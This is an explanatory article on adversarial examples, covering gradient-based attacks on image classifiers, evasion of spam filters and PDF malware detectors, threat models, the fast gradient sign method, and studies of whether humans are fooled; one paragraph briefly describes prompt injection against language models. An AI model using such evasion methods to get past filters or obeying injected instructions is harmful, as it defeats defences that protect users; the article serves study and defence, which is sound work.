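# Adversarial Examples: How Learned Classifiers Are Fooled by Designed Inputs

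## How a learned classifier decides, and how its mistakes can be searched for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately chosen to make a machine-learning model err where a reference judge, usually a person, would not. In the best-known case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then gives a wrong label, often with high confidence. Researchers have made such inputs for speech recognisers, text classifiers, malware detectors and many other systems. They study them partly as a security problem, since many people have reasons to get past a filter, and partly because an error that no person would make is evidence about what a model has learned. Both kinds of study rely on the calculus used to train a classifier, which can also be used to search for its mistakes.

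### From numbers to a label

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The input is a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An email can be represented as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each word in a vocabulary to show whether the email contains it. The classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. The function depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples whose labels are known.

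Take an image with only three pixels, x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), and a classifier with two classes, A and B. Suppose that training has produced these scores:

score A = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃
score B = x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃

A linear classifier computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the inputs, then picks the class with the highest score. If class A scores 2.4 and class B scores 1.9, the label is A. A neural network computes many such sums in layers and applies a simple nonlinear function to each layer's results before passing them to the next layer.

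Most classifiers turn scores into something like probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Here softmax gives 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B, and practitioners read these numbers as the model's confidence. But the numbers sum to one for any input, so even an image of pure static can receive a confident label if one score is well above the rest.

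Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. If A is correct, the loss in the example is 0.47. It would be zero at full confidence in A, and it grows without limit as that confidence approaches zero. For every weight, gradient descent computes the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The list of these rates is called the gradient. The method then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over many examples.

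CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that image classifiers have to work on images outside their training set. Researchers therefore report accuracy on test images they kept out of training. Three collections of labelled images are common in this field. MNIST contains handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of vehicles and animals. ImageNet contains millions of photographs, and its standard benchmark has 1,000 classes.

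### Turning the gradient on the input

The loss depends on both the weights and the input. Training adjusts the weights while holding the input fixed. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and calculate how fast the loss changes as each input value increases. The list of these rates is called the input gradient.

In the three-pixel example, raising the first pixel widens A's lead over B by 3 per unit, raising the second cuts the lead by 5 per unit, and raising the third adds equally to both scores. The input gradient is (−1.13, 1.89, 0), so the attacker raises the loss by darkening the first pixel, brightening the second and leaving the third alone. Changing the image to (0.44, 0.28, 0.80) gives A a score of 2.00 and B a score of 2.08, which flips the label to B and raises the loss from 0.47 to 0.73. A change of the same size in the opposite direction would have more than doubled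 A's lead. Because the effect depends so much on direction, random noise is a poor substitute for a search.

For a neural network the principle is the same and the bookkeeping longer. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, wrote out the result for a network with one layer of hidden units between input and output:

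∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖᵢ

Here g is the network's output, a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the score, and δₖ is the output of hidden unit k. For each hidden unit, the formula multiplies the weight vₖᵢ from input i to unit k by how strongly that unit responds at its present setting and by the weight wₖ from the unit to the output, then adds up these products over all the units. When g is very close to 0 or 1, the factor g(1 − g) is almost zero, so the gradient gives an attacker almost no guidance.

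A network's gradient changes with the input, so most attacks take a small step, recompute the gradient and step again, though the fast gradient sign method takes only one step. The search can also start from a random image. A programming exercise from the University of Toronto freezes the weights of AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, and adjusts such an image towards the class "Samoyed".

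### The size of a change and the position of the attacker

An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with another, so researchers restrict the size of the perturbation, the change added to the ordinary input. They measure this size with a norm. In the example, the perturbation was (−0.06, 0.08, 0). Its L2 norm is the straight-line length, √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10. Its L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, 0.08. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size allowed under the chosen norm.

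The choice of norm matters more as inputs get longer. An attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.08 can change all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.08, which gives the total change an L2 norm of 0.08 × √784, or 2.24. An L2 limit of 0.10 would rule that out but would let the attacker change a single pixel by 0.10. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history and survey of the field, reports that L2 and L∞ attacks on images tend to spread a faint blur over the whole picture, while attacks that limit the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm) typically produce scattered specks, like salt and pepper.

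The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker knows, what she can change and what she wants. She may want any wrong label or a specific one. If she corrupts the training data, the attack is called poisoning. Adversarial examples belong to evasion, where she can change only the inputs to a trained model. The task adds further constraints. For example, someone who disguises a malicious program must keep it harmful.

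Researchers argue most about the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, she has only the model's outputs, or less. In a gray-box attack, she has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its weights. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) regards black-box attacks as the most practical and justifies the white-box assumption as a test against the worst case. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge at all, because anyone trying to fool an animal classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and that its developers trained it on pictures of animals.

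An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. NIST treats this as a case of white-box knowledge, but the separate name is useful because a defence can look excellent against attacks that weren't designed to defeat it. Researchers working on spam and malware encountered this problem well before anyone had studied it in image networks.

### Deliberate evasion before 2013

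Naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the early 2000s, adds up evidence word by word. Each word contributes a positive amount if it is more common in spam and a negative amount if it is more common in legitimate mail, and the filter blocks a message whose total exceeds a threshold. Spammers soon learned to pad their messages with words common in legitimate mail. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between the filter's owner and the spammer. The owner loses units for every error, and loses the most for blocking a legitimate message. The spammer gains 20 units for each spam that gets through and loses one unit per added word, so up to 20 words are worth adding. A spammer who knows the filter looks for the changes that bring the total under the threshold while losing the fewest units. If adding words is the only move, the spammer can simply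 add the word with the most negative amount first and work down the list.

On a collection with 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 when the spammer did nothing and all 481 when the spammer added words. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that expects the spammer to alter messages. When a message looks innocent, the filter estimates how likely it is that a spammer using the best strategy would have produced exactly that message from spam. It missed 93. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the new filter reduced the misses from 408 to 164.

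These recoveries make the defence look stronger than it is. The new filter was built around the spammer's costs and strategy, while the spammer still assumed an ordinary filter, so the attack was adaptive only against the ordinary one. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the word-adding game over repeated rounds, and it never reached a stable state. Once spammers had used a set of innocent words, retraining made the filter treat those words as suspicious. The spammers then dropped them, and the next retraining made them innocent again. The adversary-aware filter still beat the ordinary one in every round.

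It is a strong assumption that a spammer knows the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied an attacker who lacks this knowledge but can send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones arrive. She starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and changes the first into the second a word at a time. When the result flips, the word she just changed must affect the filter's decision. For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that she can get as close as she likes to the smallest change that gets a message through, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. When features are simply present or absent, like words, deciding whether a given one can ever affect the result is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. Yet the attacker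 can still efficiently find a disguise that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes, without reconstructing the filter, provided all changes count equally.

Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median disguise took between 10 and 34 word changes, depending on the filter and on the list of words the attacker could draw from, and the median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search could not start because no swap of words in the message body revealed a word that affected the filter's decision. An attacker would also find it hard to hide thousands of test messages. The filters did not change during the experiment, and Lowd and Meek left open whether what the attacker learned would still be useful after retraining. But they had designed their algorithm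 to be easy to analyse, not to save queries. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against modern classifiers.

The attacks described so far were on linear classifiers, and for some years some researchers hoped that nonlinear ones would hold up better. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files built on a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as it can from the training examples on either side. They used a version whose boundary can curve. Biggio and Roli recount that the most aggressive evasion Šrndić and Laskov could devise succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files, and that the two attributed this to a nonlinear transformation too complex to invert. Their inference was wrong because they had tried an attack suited to linear classifiers, and its failure was weak evidence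 about how the detector would handle an attack designed for the curved boundary. An attacker also doesn't need to invert the transformation, because the gradient shows which features to change.

Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, demonstrated this the same year. Their detectors counted keywords in a PDF's structure. Deleting an object from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding one is easy, so they allowed the attack only to raise counts. They also had it move each file as far into the region classified as legitimate as the limit on changes allowed, since a defender could catch a file just past the boundary by slightly adjusting the threshold. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear SVM. The nonlinear SVM was harder to evade, but the attack succeeded against it too.

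Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool because of the vanishing gradient described above. Far from the boundary the output was nearly flat, so for many files the search stalled at once. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that draws the search towards regions where legitimate files are common, and many more attacks succeeded, which showed that the networks had seemed robust largely because of the search method. The researchers also trained a stand-in classifier on just 100 files, labelled by querying the target, and attacks computed on the stand-in worked almost as well on the target. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, describes these experiments as the first to show that nonlinear malware detectors can be evaded.

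When Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that tiny perturbations fool image classifiers, much of their work had precedents. Research on deliberate evasion was almost ten years old. The paper by Biggio and colleagues includes gradient search over the input, a neural network as the target and the use of a stand-in model. Biggio and Roli have an obvious interest in pointing out these precedents, but NIST's short history also credits the two groups with independent discoveries.

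Szegedy and colleagues were trying to find out what networks had learned, with no attacker in mind. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected that changing an image's label would require a visible change to the object or its background. Instead, they found a barely perceptible perturbation that worked for every image they tried, on networks that were then among the best available. Many of these images also fooled networks with a different number of layers or entirely separate training data, whereas Biggio and colleagues had shown transfer only between classifiers of the same type. The novelty was how small the changes were, and that they fooled networks with no obvious weakness. A spam filter that counts words does have an obvious weakness, and a spammer who exploits it leaves the extra words in plain view.

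## What counts as an adversarial example

Szegedy and colleagues treated the search for such images as an optimisation problem. Take a classifier f, an image x made of m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l that the attacker has picked. She wants the perturbation r that solves:

minimise ‖r‖₂
subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

In words, she is looking for the valid image closest to x, by straight-line distance, that the classifier labels l. An exact solution is hard to compute for a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced the strict condition on the label with a term that shrinks as the classifier moves towards it:

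minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)
subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The number c sets how heavily the search penalises changes to the image. If c is very large, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, and if it is very small, the search makes bigger changes than it needs to. The method therefore also searches over c for the smallest perturbation that still produces l. For each value of c it uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from a series of its gradients. If the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no dips apart from the lowest point, this would find the closest image that produces l. A network's loss is not convex, so the search finds a perturbation that works but cannot show that it is the smallest.

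The search for adversarial examples succeeded every time on several small MNIST networks, on AlexNet and on a car detector built from a network trained on YouTube images. Distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel, averaged 0.0065 over 64 images for AlexNet, less than two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. On MNIST, changes of about 0.06 cut accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% accuracy. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in two of the networks that adversarial changes of about 0.06 fooled every time.

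### Who decides that the model is wrong

To call an altered image an adversarial example, a researcher needs a correct label for it, a rule about which alterations are allowed, and a wrong label from the model. The model's label is the easiest of these to establish because the researcher can read it from the output. The researcher only has to decide whether any wrong label counts or just the one the attacker wanted.

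The correct label for an altered image is harder to establish, because nobody has labelled it. Szegedy and colleagues copied the label from the original, assuming that a tiny change can't alter what a picture shows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes this as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. The perturbation budget, ε, therefore limits the attacker and is also meant to keep the copied label correct. To limit the attacker realistically, ε should reflect what a real attacker can do, but to keep the label correct, it should reflect what a person would see. There is no reason to expect the same number to suit both purposes.

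Some classification tasks have correct answers that don't depend on human judgement. An analyst can run a suspicious program to find out if it does harm, and arithmetic settles whether a number is prime. In object recognition, the correct answer usually has to come from a person, and researchers disagree about whether the definition of an adversarial example should refer to human judgement. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, require that the input resemble a valid one to a human. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, object that nobody could make an adversarial example for a human if the definition required a departure from human judgement or an imperceptible change. A definition can avoid this problem by specifying whose judgement counts as correct. For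 example, the judgement of a person who studies a picture for as long as she likes can be the standard for someone who sees it for a fraction of a second.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs and supplies to cause a mistake, whether or not it is a modified version of an original image.

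### Errors of other kinds

On that view, intention separates adversarial examples from natural hard cases. Every classifier gets some ordinary inputs wrong, and Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack" in which the adversary changes nothing and hopes that her starting image is one of those inputs. They point out that many published defences against small perturbations made this attack easier by raising the error rate on ordinary test images. They also collected pictures from people who had fooled Not Hotdog for fun. Not Hotdog is a phone app that reports whether a photograph contains a hot dog, and one of the pictures showed a dachshund in a hot dog costume. Such a photograph becomes an adversarial example when someone chooses it because the classifier gets it wrong.

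Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this in the paper. He argues that, for security, the share of inputs a model gets wrong usually matters less than whether an attacker can easily find errors and repeat them. The fast gradient sign method can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images, but it causes an error nearly every time against most undefended models. His argument seems right for an attacker who can compute gradients, but much less so for the dachshund's owner.

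Fooling images, or "rubbish" examples, show nothing a person would recognise, yet the classifier labels them confidently. They are a separate case because none of the available labels is correct. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise to classifiers trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever any digit received a probability above 0.5. A neural network made errors on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% in its mistakes. A linear classifier made errors on 59.8%. An RBF network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern, made none.

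The 98.35% error rate needs some discounting. About two thirds of the values in such noise fall outside the range of real pixels, so a simple check on the input would reject it. The error rate is also partly due to the softmax. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave the network ten separate outputs, all of which could be low at once, the rate fell to 68%. Plain noise is also not adversarial, since nobody chose it for its effect on the model. The same researchers made noise images adversarial by moving them a single step along the gradient towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class, which worked 75.3% of the time on average. They could also train a network to reject plain noise without error, but noise moved by one gradient step still fooled it.

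Calling a fooling image an error assumes that people don't see the labelled object in it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, challenged that assumption by showing people published fooling images and asking them to guess the machine's label. With 48 labels to choose from, about nine in ten participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that two matches out of 48 were enough for a participant to count as agreeing. By that standard, 45% of participants would have qualified by guessing at random. Average agreement was about 10%, against 2% for guessing, and much of it came from a few images, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that does look like a chainlink fence. Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own test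 with four labels per image. Agreement with the machine was 49.8% when they chose the other three labels at random, but 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, when those labels also fitted the image's colours and shapes. The network had been more than 99% confident in its labels for the same images. So most fooling images are real errors by human standards, but someone has to check each one because a few, like the chainlink fence, do resemble their labels.

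Poisoning changes the classifier f, whereas the maker of an adversarial example leaves f unchanged. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them. A person would usually read the instructions the same way, and the model's error is following instructions it should have ignored. The attack becomes an adversarial example in the narrower sense when the attacker searches for a string of characters that has this effect on the model but would mean nothing to a person.

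### Where the size of a change is a poor guide

Standard norms are a poor measure of how different two images look to a person. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost impossible to notice, yet for most images it is a large change in every standard norm. Pictures at the same L2 distance from an original can look nearly identical to it or badly damaged. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST classifier with the best record against L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. They let an attack alter only the background, defined as pixels more than two steps away from any bright stroke. The digits stayed perfectly legible, but the classifier got none of them right. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model. A person would call these classifications errors, even though the altered images lie far outside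 the limit that the classifier was built for.

A larger budget would not have solved the problem. Gilmer and colleagues note that a budget large enough to include the background attack would also include images of other digits. If an attacker with that budget redraws a 3 as an 8, the copied label is still 3, so a classifier that correctly answers 8 is marked wrong. A classifier that still answers 3 has made the real mistake. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies this reverse error, in which the model keeps its label after a large change. It treats as an open question whether resistance to small perturbations gives any protection against large ones.

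A limit on the distance from an original input doesn't apply when the attacker has no original. Spammers who put advertisements into images, for example, compose each picture from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by which inputs they are free to submit, and looked for a realistic case of each type.

| What the attacker may submit | Example in Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that no person could tell | None found |
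| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face recognition while guards watch |
| Any input that delivers a required content | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Most research on defences had claimed to be about the empty row. People watching a pirated match don't mind a cropped picture, and an attacker who would prefer an invisible change can usually settle for a visible one. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that Goodfellow and colleagues had meant the norm as a toy problem, chosen because it is easy to score, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018, they report, the best solutions did not seem to. Their criticism applies to work that claims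 to improve security, and it doesn't weaken the 2013 finding as evidence about what networks learn. Changes too small to see are the most informative for that purpose, because they leave no doubt about the right answer.

### Whether people have adversarial examples

Wiyatno and colleagues compare adversarial examples to optical illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two lines look unequal, but measuring them with a ruler shows that they are equal. However, people design illusions by hand, and few illusions resemble a slightly altered photograph. Whether a small, computed change to a photograph can mislead a person is a separate question, and it is hard to test because nobody can compute a brain's input gradient.

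Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, hoping they would also fool people. They added a layer to the networks that blurs an image towards its edges, as the eye does. The perturbations changed each pixel by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, which is large for this field and visible on the screen. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it kept its size and texture but no longer matched the image. Participants were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the control images in 22 of 35 cases for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage, where each case is one participant.

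Lower accuracy could just mean that the perturbation had spoiled the picture. In a further test, both of the labels offered were wrong. Participants might see an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the targeted animal more often than chance, which damage to the picture alone would not explain. Elsayed and colleagues argue that they had fooled people without changing what the images showed, because a person with unlimited time generally still gave the original label.

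Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), who include several of the same researchers, report the brief-viewing experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, with the same numbers of participants. They put the rise in errors over the control at 4 to 9 percentage points. They also ran the cat and dog test on 50 people with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% for the adversarial images and 8.9% for the control, so part of the original effect may have come from perturbations that hid useful detail.

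Their main experiments removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 brightness levels. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, the researchers perturbed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", then asked which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. In other blocks of trials, they asked which looked more like a truck. People's choices shifted with the question, so they weren't just picking the cleaner or the more distorted image. With changes of only 2 levels, people followed the perturbation on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that wasn't used to make the images followed it on 85.3%.

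The 52% result is statistically solid, but the effect is very small. Neither choice contradicted what the photograph showed, so the figure is not an error rate. When people had to name the object, they made few mistakes even at 16 levels. The experiment shows that people are slightly sensitive to the patterns that mislead networks, but the images don't count as adversarial examples for people, because an adversarial example has to produce a wrong answer.

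In the same year, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) reported a much larger effect in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They computed perturbations with ordinary networks and with adversarially trained ones, which had learned from adversarial examples made against them during training. They then showed the perturbed images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. The perturbations were limited to an L2 size of 30, while the typical distance between two images is about 130. Random changes of size 30 don't disturb human recognition. Perturbations from the ordinary networks hardly affected people, but those from the adversarially trained networks moved about 90% of answers away from the original category. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by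 chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

A budget of 30 is small compared with the distance between photographs, but it works out at about 20 brightness levels per pixel value, roughly twelve times the average distortion that fooled AlexNet in 2013. That is enough to add some features of another animal. If an altered photograph of a dog looks like a frog to most people, they are wrong according to the label copied from the original. But if human judgment determines the correct label, the picture now shows a frog, and a network that still answers "dog" is wrong. Elsayed and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty, noting that anyone who wants to show that people with unlimited time can be fooled will need a better source of truth than people looking at pictures. Gaziv and colleagues did not have one, so their result can count as an adversarial example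 for humans only if the original photograph's label is still correct for the altered one.

A definition that uses people as the judge therefore has to say how much time they had, which answers they could choose from, and how much they agreed. When the changes are as small as those of 2013, it is safe to copy the original image's label. With larger changes, people have to judge the altered image itself, and then the original is no longer needed. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist small perturbations and searched the output of an image generator for pictures that two of the classifiers confidently labelled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten answers for each of 1,008 pictures. The majority view of the others predicted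 an individual's answer about 86% of the time, so most of the pictures had a fairly clear human label despite having no original.

Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The four rates had to average 50%, because the two classifiers compared on each picture always gave opposite answers, so every human answer matched exactly one of them. The test could still have identified a single classifier that saw as people do. In the researchers' simulation, such a classifier would have scored about 86%, and none of the four came close. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among those 17, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that classifiers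 with better scores against small perturbations agreed with people more often.

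## The explanation from linearity and the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively explained their 2013 finding by suggesting that adversarial examples lie in pockets of input space so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely spread that every test image has one nearby. Similarly, rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every real number, although a real number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) describe a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gives the wrong answer for every rational number. It would pass any test on randomly drawn real numbers, even though every number in the test would have errors arbitrarily close to it. The comparison doesn't explain why training would produce such a rule. Szegedy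 and colleagues pointed to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks as a possible cause of adversarial examples. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

### Small changes that add up

The argument from linearity starts with the limited precision of sensors. Digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. If every pixel changes by less than this amount, a classifier should give the same label, because the camera would not have recorded the change.

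A linear model can violate this expectation. Adding a perturbation η to the image x changes its score by w·η, the sum of each change multiplied by its weight. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε does the most damage by changing every input by the full ε, in the direction that its weight makes harmful. All the terms then push the score the same way, and the size of the shift is:

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n

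Here n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel does not depend on n, but the shift grows in proportion to n.

A linear classifier for MNIST images might have 784 inputs and weights that are all either 0.05 or −0.05. It converts its score s to a confidence with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is the two-class version of the softmax. A score of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can lower the score by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92, which reduces the confidence to 0.13. If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, each pixel still moves the score by 0.005, but the movements mostly cancel. The total is typically about 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, which changes the confidence by less than two percentage points. The attacker's advantage over noise is a factor of √n, which is 28 here and about 390 for a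 colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. This accounts for a 2013 finding that networks tolerated random noise much larger than the perturbations that fooled them.

The last premise extends the argument to neural networks. These are not linear, but their designers try to keep them nearly linear to make training easier, which also helps an attacker. The most common hidden unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Older sigmoid units have an S-shaped response, and practitioners tune them to operate mostly on its steep, nearly straight middle part. On the flat parts, a unit passes back almost no gradient, which slows training and also stalled the early attacks on PDF detectors.

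Goodfellow and colleagues thought a network could avoid being vulnerable. With enough hidden units, it can approximate a function that is flat around each training image and changes only in between, which no linear model can do. But ordinary training only optimizes for correct answers on the training images, so it does not favour such a function.

### One step along the signs of the gradient

If a network's loss J is nearly linear around an image, its value after a small change η is approximately:

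J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + ηₙgₙ

where g is the input gradient. This has the same form as the linear score, with gradients in place of weights, so the same reasoning gives the most harmful change within an L∞ budget of ε. Each ηᵢ should have the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ:

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs one gradient calculation, whereas the 2013 method needed a long search for each image. In the three-pixel example from the start, FGSM with ε = 0.08 darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by 0.08 each, which turns A's lead of 0.50 into a deficit of 0.14.

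FGSM is exact for logistic regression, the linear classifier in the MNIST example. Write the two labels as y = 1 and y = −1. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ʸˢ), which rises as the product ys falls, so the attacker wants ys as low as possible. The gradient of the loss with respect to each input has the sign of −ywᵢ. FGSM therefore lowers ys by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), and no perturbation within the budget can lower it further. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test images and 99% of test images perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

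For a deep network, a single step is the best attack only if the loss stays close to linear over the whole distance. How often the step succeeds is therefore a test of the hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results:

| Model | Data and ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layer | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
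| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Ensemble of 12 maxout networks | MNIST, 0.25 | 91.1% | Not given |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST, 0.25 | 97.5% | Not given |
| RBF network | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Experiments with the ensemble and the generative model tested rival explanations. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging twelve networks with different random starting points should have removed most of them. Averaging barely helped, and the ensemble still misclassified 87.9% of altered images when the attack targeted only one of its members. Another idea was that a model that also learns what digits look like would be harder to fool. The MP-DBM, a type of Boltzmann machine, learns this and misclassified only 0.88% of unaltered images, but it failed on nearly every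 altered one.

The RBF network was wrong more than half the time. But its confidence was only 1.2% when it was wrong, compared with an average of 60.6% on ordinary images, so a user could have discarded most of the errors by rejecting low-confidence answers. This fits the hypothesis, because an RBF unit's response shrinks with distance, while a linear unit's response keeps growing. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with similar units, every version that resisted the attack also had a high error rate on its training data.

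They also followed one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction, from large negative values of ε to large positive ones. The ten class scores were nearly piecewise linear in ε. The network gave the right answer only in a narrow range around the original image, and its wrong answers were stable over wide ranges of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. If errors fill broad regions, an attacker needs only roughly the right direction and a large enough step. That would also help explain why different networks often make the same mistake on the same image.

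Most of these experiments do not test the premise about sensors. On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 is 64 of 255 brightness levels, far more than a camera would discard. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this value by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits easily. A demonstration on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, does fit the premise. It changed the label of a photograph with an ε of 0.007, the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

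### Whether more inputs make a model more fragile

Tanay and Griffin mainly object to the formula ε·m·n. The shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but so does the ordinary score w·x if the weights and pixels keep the same typical values. Their ratio then stays constant, so a larger image is no easier to attack.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, filling in the new pixels by interpolation and adding a little noise. A linear SVM had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the test images, they needed a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Spread over all the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the attack was no less visible on the larger images, even though they had 51 times as many inputs.

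Whether the ratio stays constant depends on how well the weights match the image. Suppose again that the weights have size 0.05, and that pixel values are typically about 0.5. If all the weights push the score the same way, the score is 0.05 × 0.5 × 784 = 19.6, and an attack that changes it by 3.92 is a fifth of the score. If the weights have random signs, most of the terms cancel and the score is typically about 0.7, so the same attack is more than five times the score. With 40,000 pixels, the attack is still a fifth of the score when the weights all push the same way, but 40 times the score when their signs are random. Interpolation gives neighbouring pixels similar values, and the SVM gave them similar weights, so the enlarged digits behaved like the well-matched case. The objection is correct that a large number of inputs is not enough to make a linear model fragile, but it does make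 the model fragile when the weights match the images poorly.

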